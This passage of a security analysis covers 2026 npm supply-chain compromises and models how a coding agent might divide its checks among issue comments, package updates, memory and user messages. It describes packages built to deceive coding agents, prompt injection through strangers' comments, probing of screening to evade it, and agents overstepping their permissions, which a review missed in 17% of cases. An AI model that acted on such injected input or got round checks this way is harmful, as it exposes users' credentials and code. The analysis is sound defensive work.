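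Removing the malicious packages took longer than finding them. The Axios attackers used Saayman's account to delete warnings from the project's GitHub page. Another maintainer responded but couldn't lock out the compromised account because it had more permissions. TanStack's maintainers couldn't withdraw most of their own packages because npm doesn't allow this when other packages depend on them. They had to ask npm's security team, and people could still install the malicious versions in the meantime. For OpenAPI React Query Codegen, Socket published a warning in under an hour, but Wiz (2026) found that the malicious versions stayed available for about three hours.

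Luck also played a part. TanStack's maintainers think an attacker who hadn't broken the tests could have gone unnoticed for hours longer. The times in the table are therefore a poor guide to how fast people would catch a more careful attacker, and the table doesn't include attacks that nobody has found.

GHAPPIER shows the risk of relying only on withdrawing a hostile version. A new version replaced the hostile one within 36 minutes, but the main vulnerability databases still had no entry when CloudSEK published its report on 20 September. A project whose lockfile had recorded the hostile version would have kept using it, and nothing would have prompted its owner to check.

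### What GitHub changed

GitHub, which owns npm, made a series of changes during 2026. Its *Disrupting supply chain attacks on npm and GitHub Actions* groups them by the stage of an attack they interrupt. The table compares six of them with that year's attacks.

| Change | What it could have interrupted | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| Important npm accounts become read-only for 72 hours after an email change or use of a recovery code | Axios, where the attackers changed the email address | An attacker who leaves the address alone |
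| Workflows that strangers can trigger may no longer alter the shared cache | TanStack | An attacker with access to the main branch |
| Optional second approval before npm releases a package | TanStack and OpenAPI React Query Codegen | An attacker who controls the approver's computer |
| npm 12 turns off installation scripts by default | Axios and TanStack | Code that runs when a program loads or starts the package |
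| Unused trusted-publishing settings expire after 48 hours | The abandoned-name flaw | Capture of a repository still in use |
| Dependabot, GitHub's update service, waits three days before proposing a new version | Any attack that someone catches within three days | Direct installations, and attacks that stay hidden longer |

Of these, the approval step probably helps most against malicious releases with valid attestations, because it takes place on npm, outside the project's repository. The GHAPPIER attacker could edit the release workflow and remove any safeguard written into it. But GitHub made the step optional, and it would add little protection if a maintainer approved every release by habit.

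It would also have been weak against the Axios attackers, who controlled the maintainer's computer and might have waited and approved the release themselves. Adventures in Nodeland argues for a second maintainer to approve releases of the most popular 0.1% of packages. VentureBeat recommends two-person approval for any package with more than 10,000 weekly downloads. Either rule would be hard on the many projects with only one active maintainer, and would delay their urgent fixes until a second person could approve them.

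Turning off installation scripts blocks a very common way of running malware, but attackers had other ways before many users could have upgraded. The AsyncAPI malware ran when a program loaded the package, and GHAPPIER ran when someone started the tool server. Since people usually install a package to run it, turning off the scripts mostly delays an attack until the package is first used. Some popular packages also need their scripts, so users have to approve exceptions.

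### Waiting before installing a new release

With a waiting period, the installer ignores any version younger than a set age, regardless of who published it or how good its attestation is. This gives others time to find problems. Public warnings about the compromised releases of Axios, TanStack and OpenAPI React Query Codegen all appeared within hours, so a one-day wait would have protected a user who checked for warnings before installing.

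A minimum-age rule has to measure the age of the version rather than the age of the package. On 30 March, about 18 hours before the hostile Axios release, the attackers published a first version of the new dependency, apparently a harmless copy of a real package. UNU's *When Trust Becomes a Weapon* interprets this as a way to avoid alarms about brand-new packages. The attackers added the malware in a second version, 22 minutes before the Axios release. A twelve-hour minimum age for packages would have let the dependency through, but the same minimum for versions would have blocked it.

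A version's age can also mislead when an old malicious version becomes available again. In September 2026, two compromised GitHub Actions, which are reusable steps for build workflows, came back online with their malicious version tags intact. Zanki (2026) reports in *Re-Enabled GitHub Actions Expose Thousands of Repositories to Mini Shai-Hulud* that this exposed thousands of repositories. A waiting period that started on the date of those tags would already have expired. Projects that had tied each action to the exact contents of an earlier, clean version would have been safe.

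If everyone waited before installing new releases, scanners would still find some attacks, because they examine releases whether or not anyone has installed them. But they are better at finding crude malware than subtle backdoors. The xz Utils backdoor was public for about a month before it was discovered, so a three-day wait would not have helped. Attackers could also make their code lie dormant for a week, although this would give researchers more time to find it.

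The main cost is that the wait also delays repairs. Let m be the share of releases that are hostile and that somebody will expose during the wait, and let v be the share that fix a flaw which attackers would use against this user during the wait. If the losses from the two kinds of attack are Lₘ and Lᵥ, waiting is worthwhile when

m × Lₘ > v × Lᵥ

Suppose one release in 50,000 is hostile. One in 5,000 fixes a serious flaw, and each such flaw has a 2% chance of leading to an attack on this user within three days. Then v is one in 250,000, and if the losses are equal, waiting prevents five times as much harm as it causes. If attackers are already using the flaw and that chance is 50%, waiting causes five times as much harm as it prevents. These figures are illustrative. GitHub gives no estimate of either share, and the balance will differ between a program that faces the internet and one that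 runs on a single laptop.

GitHub exempts security updates from the delay, so Dependabot still proposes them immediately. This removes most of the harm from waiting when a public advisory identifies the fix. It doesn't help when maintainers fix a flaw without announcing it or haven't yet published an advisory. The exemption also gives attackers a reason to make a malicious release look like an urgent fix, so whoever decides what counts as a security update becomes another trusted source.

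### When an agent does the installing

Dependabot's wait applies only to the updates it proposes. A coding agent that installs the latest version of a package directly doesn't wait unless its installer enforces a minimum age. Some installers, including pnpm, have a setting for this.

Agents also change the number of packages installed. Zorz reports an estimate by Bloom Security, based on data from dozens of organisations, that agents install about 70 packages a month on a typical computer and nearly 350 on a developer's machine, without counting dependencies. Bloom sells security products, and its customers may not be typical. But if the higher figure is about right, agents make some 4,200 installations a year on each developer's machine. Suppose one package in a thousand is hostile for three hours a year, and the agent always installs the latest version. The chance of at least one hostile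 installation would be about 0.14% per machine per year. A company with 10,000 such machines could expect about 14 hostile installations a year, and dependencies would raise that number.

Attackers also seem to design attacks specifically for agents. ReversingLabs describes malicious packages from the group Famous Chollima that have been better at deceiving coding agents than at deceiving people. The package the agent chooses contains no malware but loads a second package that does. The Axios attackers used the same method, with a real project as the first package. In both cases, an agent that examined only the package it had asked for would have missed the malware.

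An attacker who compromises an agent can use it to compromise a trusted source. Golan Myers of Bloom gives the example of an agent running on the computer of someone who maintains a popular package. If the agent installs a compromised package for an unrelated project, the attacker can use the maintainer's access to publish a malicious version of the popular one. Mini Shai-Hulud has already spread between people's computers this way, and agents that install packages without supervision would give it more opportunities to spread.

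An agent could do some checks that people skip as tedious. In the hostile Axios release, the source code was unchanged and the list of dependencies had one new entry that no code used. A program could flag that combination in any update, and an agent could then look into why the entry was there. GHAPPIER would have been harder to spot, since it was one line in a 99-kilobyte file. Shan's assistants almost never opened even a signature before installing, so developers would have to build such a check into the installer or require it explicitly. They would also have to decide which of several thousand installations a year to check.

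## How much checking each source should get

How developers should divide an agent's checking among sources depends on whether attackers will keep behaving as they have or switch to the sources that are checked least.

### If the risk is fixed

An installer can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a valid attestation should reassure them. They multiply the odds of an attack by the share of malicious releases that carry one, divided by the share of honest releases that do. If 90% of honest releases and 5% of malicious ones carry a valid attestation (all figures here are invented), seeing one divides the odds of an attack by 18. If attackers then learn to publish through projects' own workflows, as they did with TanStack, and the malicious share rises to 60%, seeing one cuts the odds by only a third, even though the signature is just as sound. A missing attestation is still a warning, but it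 multiplies the odds by 4 instead of 9.5.

A check is worth making when

p × d × L > c

where p is the probability of an attack, d is the chance that the check detects it, L is the loss if it succeeds and c is the cost of checking. Suppose one release in 1,000 is malicious, a check catches 80% of attacks, a successful attack costs $100,000 and a check costs $10. Checking a release at random saves $80 on average, so it is worthwhile. If the release has an attestation that divides the odds by 18, a check saves about $4.45 and the installer should skip it. If the attestation cuts the odds by only a third, a check saves about $53 and is worth making again.

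The size of the possible loss matters as much as the probability of an attack. If the package will run next to production passwords and an attack would cost $1 million, a check saves about $44 on average, even with the more reassuring attestation.

Airport screeners faced this problem before AI agents did. In 2009 the computer scientist William Press analyzed, in the journal PNAS, how often to search passengers whom a profile marks as risky. Blakeslee's *Math Backs Limited Profiling in Airport Screening* reports his conclusion that screeners should search people who are 100 times as risky only 10 times as often, 10 being the square root of 100.

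Hoogstrate and Klaassen (2013), in *Information Weighted Sampling for Detecting Rare Items in Finite Populations*, give a short derivation. Exactly one of N items is hostile. Item i is the hostile one with probability pᵢ, and each inspection picks item i with probability qᵢ. If item i is hostile, finding it takes 1/qᵢ inspections on average, so the overall average is

Σ pᵢ / qᵢ

The average is lowest when qᵢ is proportional to √pᵢ. If inspectors pick suspects in direct proportion to their risk, every term equals 1 and the average is N, the same as for picking at random. They inspect the same few innocent suspects too often.

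Suppose one package in a set of 1,000 is malicious, and ten of the packages are 100 times as risky as the rest. Finding the malicious one takes 1,000 inspections on average if inspectors pick at random or in proportion to risk, and 597 if they pick in proportion to the square root of risk. But this square-root rule assumes that inspectors can't remember which packages they have cleared. Software can store a hash of every version it has checked, so it can start with the riskiest packages and work down the list, which takes 254 inspections on average.

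When a check can miss a hostile item, the best checking rate becomes proportional to √(pᵢ/sᵢ), where sᵢ is the chance that checking item i reveals it as hostile if it is. So if two sources are equally risky, the one whose attacks are harder to recognise should get more checks.

Hoogstrate and Klaassen also report an objection from another researcher, Meng, that when screeners can make only a limited number of searches, the attacker may get through, so they should try to make that unlikely rather than minimise the average number of searches. At a single checkpoint with fixed risks, this means searching only the riskiest people, which works only until attackers find out who those people are.

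### If the attacker chooses the source

A simple model shows what changes when attackers respond to the checks. Let V be the value of a successful attack to the attacker, q the share of a source's inputs that the agent checks, d the chance that a check detects an attack, and k the attacker's cost of using that source. The attacker's average gain is

V(1 − dq) − k

If this gain is higher for one source than for the others, the attacker will use that source. To remove the advantage, the defender sets the gain to the same value u everywhere, which gives

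q = (V − k − u) / (dV)

The table uses invented values of V = 100, d = 0.8 and u = 20. The units could be thousands of dollars.

| Source | Cost to the attacker, k | Attacker's gain with no checks | Checking rate that holds the gain to 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's issue comment | 1 | 99 | 0.99 |
| Update to a little-known package | 20 | 80 | 0.75 |
| Update to an established package | 50 | 50 | 0.38 |

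Because of its origin, the established package gets well under half as many checks as the issue comment. But if the agent stops checking it, the attacker's gain there rises from 20 to 50, making it the best target of the three. In this model, the agent can safely leave a source unchecked only if using it would cost the attacker at least 80.

The model assumes that the attacker knows the checking rates, cares only about the average gain, and loses nothing but k when caught. It also assumes that an attack is worth the same through any source and that checks work equally well on all of them. If attackers risked arrest, lower rates would be enough. If they misjudged the rates, they might attack the wrong source, but a defender can't count on that.

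The least realistic assumption is that V is the same everywhere. An attacker who takes over a package that many agents install can attack all of them with no more effort than attacking one. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) makes the related point that agents become more valuable targets as they do more for their users. If the established package's popularity doubles V to 200, the checking rate has to rise from 0.38 to 0.81. If V is 1,000, the attacker still gains 150 even when the agent checks every update. The agent would then need a better check, or some way of making the attack less valuable.

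A source that many people trust is probably also harder to capture, which raises k. But k doesn't necessarily rise as fast as popularity. OpenAPI React Query Codegen was popular, yet a stranger could start a release by posting a comment.

### Attackers who test the checks

The model assumes that attackers know how heavily the agent checks each source. Chakrabarti and Strauss (2002), in *Carnival Booth*, a paper for a course at MIT, showed how attackers could find this out. The United States was then using a system called CAPS to score airline passengers against a secret profile and select some for a thorough search. Passengers could tell when they had been selected, so a terrorist group could send members on harmless flights and then assign the attack to a member who had never been selected.

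Suppose the airport can search 8% of passengers thoroughly. If it picks them all at random, every attacker has an 8% chance of a search. If it picks 6% by profile and 2% at random, an attacker who has learned that the profile doesn't select them has only a 2% chance. Chakrabarti and Strauss assumed that a thorough search catches 75% of attackers and ordinary screening 25%. The airport would then catch

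0.08 × 75% + 0.92 × 25% = 29%

of attackers with random searches, but only

0.02 × 75% + 0.98 × 25% = 26%

with the profile. In their simulations, profiling did worse than random searches once an attacker had made four flights without being selected.

The gap of three points is small, and they picked the detection rates arbitrarily. They also assumed that the group could always find a member whom the profile would miss. Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, replied that testing the system can deter attackers. In their example, a lone attacker has a 60% chance of being someone the system selects for a thorough search. That search would catch them 85% of the time, ordinary screening would catch them 20% of the time, and they will attack only if their chance of success is at least 25%. Without a test flight, their chance is 41%, so they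 go ahead. A test flight shows them whether the system selects them. If it does, their chance of success is only 15% and they give up. Otherwise it is 80% and they attack, so the overall chance of a successful attack falls to 32%.

This deterrent would probably be weak against people who attack agents through issue comments. An attacker who fails with one account can open another, or test attacks privately on their own copy of the same coding agent. The deterrent could matter more to someone who has taken over a package account, because a test release might alert the owner and lose the attacker an account that is hard to replace.

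Chakrabarti and Strauss agree with their critics that better screening for everyone is the most useful improvement. In their model, raising the detection rate of ordinary screening from 25% to 40% increases the share of attackers caught from 29% to 42.8%. Martonosi and Barnett explain why with an approximation for the chance of stopping an attack,

Q ≈ p₁ + Cε

where p₁ is the detection rate of ordinary screening, C is the chance that the profile selects the attacker, and ε is how much a thorough search adds. A small improvement in p₁ counts in full, while an improvement in C counts only in proportion to ε, and the reverse. For a coding agent, ordinary screening might mean a malware scan of every package, whoever published it.

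### Trusted travellers

Trusted-traveller programmes are the closest match to an agent that is less suspicious of good sources. Travellers who pass a background check get lighter screening, and screeners spend the time saved on everyone else. *Assessing the Security Benefits of a Trusted Traveler Program* (Jackson, Chan and LaTourrette, 2011), from the US research institute RAND, modelled such a programme. It assumed that some attackers would apply for trusted status and that the background check would reject 70% of them, along with 20% of innocent applicants.

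Without the programme, 20 of 100 attackers got past the checkpoint. The table shows how many got past with the programme when screeners reduced screening for trusted travellers by the best possible amount.

| Share of the public that applies | No attackers apply | A quarter apply | Half apply | All apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 25% | 14.8 | 18.5 | 19.8 | 20.0 |
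| 50% | 8.9 | 13.3 | 16.7 | 19.6 |

Lighter checks for trusted people can therefore improve security even when some attackers obtain trusted status. But where the table shows 20.0, it was best to reduce screening barely or not at all. In some of the other cases, cutting screening too much let more attackers through than having no programme. A background check that rejected 90% of attackers lowered the bottom-right figure from 19.6 to 13.3, so better vetting helps most when many attackers apply.

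Checking trusted travellers less improves security only if the effort saved goes into checking other travellers. RAND's *Costs, Benefits, and Efficiency of Aviation Security Measures* (2012) states this as a requirement. Similarly, a coding agent that skips checks on attested packages saves time, but it improves security only if it uses that time to check other packages.

Jackson and colleagues varied the share of attackers who apply but didn't let attackers choose whether to apply. If attackers applied whenever applying improved their chances, the results would move towards the right of the table. The model also includes only one way onto the aircraft, and the researchers warn that vetting might push attackers towards jobs at the airport instead.

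*Security Analysis of TSA PreCheck* (Schneier, 2016) quotes a later analysis of the actual US programme, which found that it probably increased risk reduction by up to 1% and at worst lowered risk reduction by 0.1%. These effects are small compared with the differences in RAND's table. Saving time and money seems to be as much a reason for such programmes as catching attackers.

### Random checks of trusted sources

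Trusted sources still need some checking, because they can stop deserving that trust. Jackson and colleagues kept screening for trusted travellers at no less than 25% of the normal level, a figure they chose arbitrarily, in case somebody forced or tricked one into carrying a weapon. They also suggested varying the screening at random and repeating background checks at unpredictable times to catch people who had changed since they were approved. Software package accounts need these checks at least as much, because they can change hands overnight.

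For a coding agent, the installer could randomly select some updates to trusted packages and send them for the same examination as unknown packages. The selection should happen outside the model, where nothing in the package can influence it. The examination has to cover the package's contents, because rechecking TanStack's attestations would only have confirmed that they were valid.

A low rate of random checks does little to deter an attacker with a single target. In the invented example above, checking 5% of the established package's updates lowers the attacker's gain from 50 to 46, while checking 38% lowers it to 20. In the analysis that Schneier quotes, randomly sending some PreCheck members through normal screening also made little difference. But PreCheck members still get some screening in the fast lane, whereas an agent may not check a trusted package at all.

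Random checks are much more powerful when many agents share what they find. Suppose 1,000 agents install the same hostile update, each has a 1% chance of examining it, and an examination detects the attack 80% of the time. If the examinations succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one agent raises the alarm is

1 − (1 − 0.01 × 0.8)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.97%

This partly offsets the greater value of attacking a popular source. But if every agent uses the same scanner, they all miss the same attacks, so a thousand checks catch no more than one and the chance of an alarm is back to about 80%. An alarm also comes too late for agents that have already installed the update, so shared checks work best with a waiting period before installation.

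Random checks also give developers evidence about their trusted sources. A team that examines only suspicious packages will find attacks only among those packages, and may take this as proof that the others are safe. Strong evidence requires many random checks, though. If n random checks find no attacks, and the checks never miss one, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3/n of updates are hostile. At that confidence, a thousand clean checks would put the limit at about 0.3%, and lowering it to one update in 50,000 would take about 150,000 clean checks.

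### Making a successful attack worth less

In the model of attacker choice, a defender can also reduce what a successful attack is worth. If restricting the agent's permissions cut that value from 100 to 50, holding the attacker's gain to 20 would require checking 73% of issue comments, 25% of updates to little-known packages and no updates to established ones. With equal numbers of each, that is less than half as much checking as before.

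OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) recommends this approach. It says an attack needs both a way to influence the agent (a "source", such as a web page) and a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context (a "sink", such as sending data to a third party). OpenAI argues that filters on incoming text usually miss well-developed attacks, because recognising them is as hard as recognising a lie, often without the necessary context. It compares the agent to a customer service worker who can issue refunds. Some customers will deceive the worker, so the company caps the refunds.

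An article published by O'Reilly applies the same idea to payments. Before an agent's payment goes through, ordinary software checks it against fixed limits, whatever the agent's reason for proposing it. In the article's example, the software rejects a $1.2 million invoice because the limit is $50,000, and a person has to approve anything above $10,000. An attacker could still submit many $9,000 invoices, so the software would also need to limit the total.

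Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns this into a rule for designing agents. Within a session, an agent may have at most two of these properties:

- A: it processes untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it can access sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate with the outside world.

An agent that needs all three must have supervision, such as a person approving its actions. Our coding agent reads strangers' comments, can see passwords and can publish code, so it breaks the rule. Its developer could remove the passwords while it works on an issue, or let it prepare a fix but not publish it. Labels like those in FIDES could enforce either restriction when the agent reads its first comment.

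The rule still depends on judging where inputs come from. An agent can meet it by removing property A, as in Meta's examples of an email agent that reads messages only from trustworthy senders and an internal coding agent that filters its inputs by author. But a message from a friend's hijacked mailbox would pass the first filter, and an update from a hijacked package account could pass the second. The rule also doesn't prevent an agent from giving its user a false answer based on a poisoned page, as Meta acknowledges.

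Some limits don't depend on deciding whom to trust. To avoid leaking private data in web addresses, ChatGPT looks up the exact address in an index of public pages, compiled without access to any user's conversations. An address that contains someone's private data is unlikely to be in the index. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) explains that a list of trusted sites was not enough, because a trusted site can redirect the agent elsewhere and a strict list produces so many false alarms that people stop reading them. The index lookup would probably have caught ForcedLeak, because the full address contained customers' details, but it doesn't check whether the content of a page is true or safe.

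### Three policies for one coding agent

These results make it possible to compare three ways of treating the coding agent's inputs.

| Input | Equal suspicion | Suspicion by origin alone | Suspicion by origin and possible harm, with random checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger's issue comment | Full check | Full check | Light check to read it, and no access to passwords or publishing afterwards |
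| Dependency update | Full check | None if the publisher is well known and the attestation is valid | Scan and isolated installation for all, and a full check at random or before it can reach anything sensitive |
| Note from the agent's memory | Full check | None, since the agent wrote it | Same trust as its original source, and a new check before an important action |
| Message from the user | Full check | None | Follow it, but scan pasted text at random and confirm destructive actions |

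The numbers from the attacker-choice model allow a rough comparison of these policies. The next table divides the same total amount of checking among the three outside sources from that example, assuming each supplies the same number of inputs. The figures are again invented. In the last row, the defender allows for the attacker's choice but has not yet restricted what the agent can do.

| Policy | Issue comment | Little-known package | Established package | Attacker's best gain |
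|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal suspicion | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 43, through the comment |
| Origin alone | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 41, through the established package |
| Rates that allow for the attacker's choice | 0.99 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 20, through any of them |

Checking every source with equal suspicion wastes effort on inputs that are rarely hostile, and it wears people out. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts, which suggests that many approve out of habit. Automated checks also make mistakes. According to Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion*, Anthropic's automated review wrongly stopped 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of actual cases in which the agent overstepped. At that false-alarm rate, a check on package updates would raise about 200 false alarms for every hostile update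 if one update in 50,000 were hostile.

Defenders of equal suspicion have a good argument for running quick automated checks, like malware scans, on every input. Software doesn't get tired, and Anthropic found that its automated review matched or outperformed manual review on every measure it tested. Equal treatment also gives attackers no favoured group to join, and the airport studies found that better screening for everyone was the best investment. The argument is much weaker for checks that need a person or an hour of computing.

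Setting suspicion by origin alone fails when an attacker captures a trusted source, because the agent then checks the attacker's inputs least. Such capture is usually difficult, and RAND's model of trusted-traveller screening still showed a benefit when some attackers obtained trusted status. But that benefit depended on keeping a minimum level of screening for trusted travellers and moving the saved effort elsewhere, and a policy of accepting trusted inputs unchecked does neither. Origin alone is a better basis for deciding whose instructions to obey, since a stranger's comment should not gain the user's authority however carefully it is worded.

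Combining origin with possible harm avoids both problems but is harder to put into practice. Willison quotes advice from OpenAI's head of security in October 2025 to use the company's browser agent while logged in only for "well-scoped actions on very trusted sites". Adding ingredients to a shopping cart was fine, but asking the agent to read all of one's email and do whatever was needed was riskier. The line is harder to draw for a coding agent, whose user may want it to read a stranger's bug report, fix the code and publish the result without stopping. Isolating each step also takes work, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolation as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability.

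The most serious objection to the combined policy is that it depends on numbers nobody knows. Suppose a defender checks 38% of the established package's updates and believes that capturing the package would cost an attacker 50. If a flaw in the release workflow has lowered that cost to 5, the attacker's gain is 65 instead of 20. The defender may not learn about the flaw until someone exploits it.

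However, developers know more about the possible harm than about how difficult an attack would be. They can list what their agent can read, change and send, and remove what a task doesn't need. These limits hold even if the estimate of the source was wrong. Before an important action, the agent can also look up a claim, as Claude Opus 5 did successfully in all of Bronder's trials that included a lookup tool. Estimates of attack difficulty then affect only how often developers check each source beyond that, and they can adjust those rates as random checks turn up problems.
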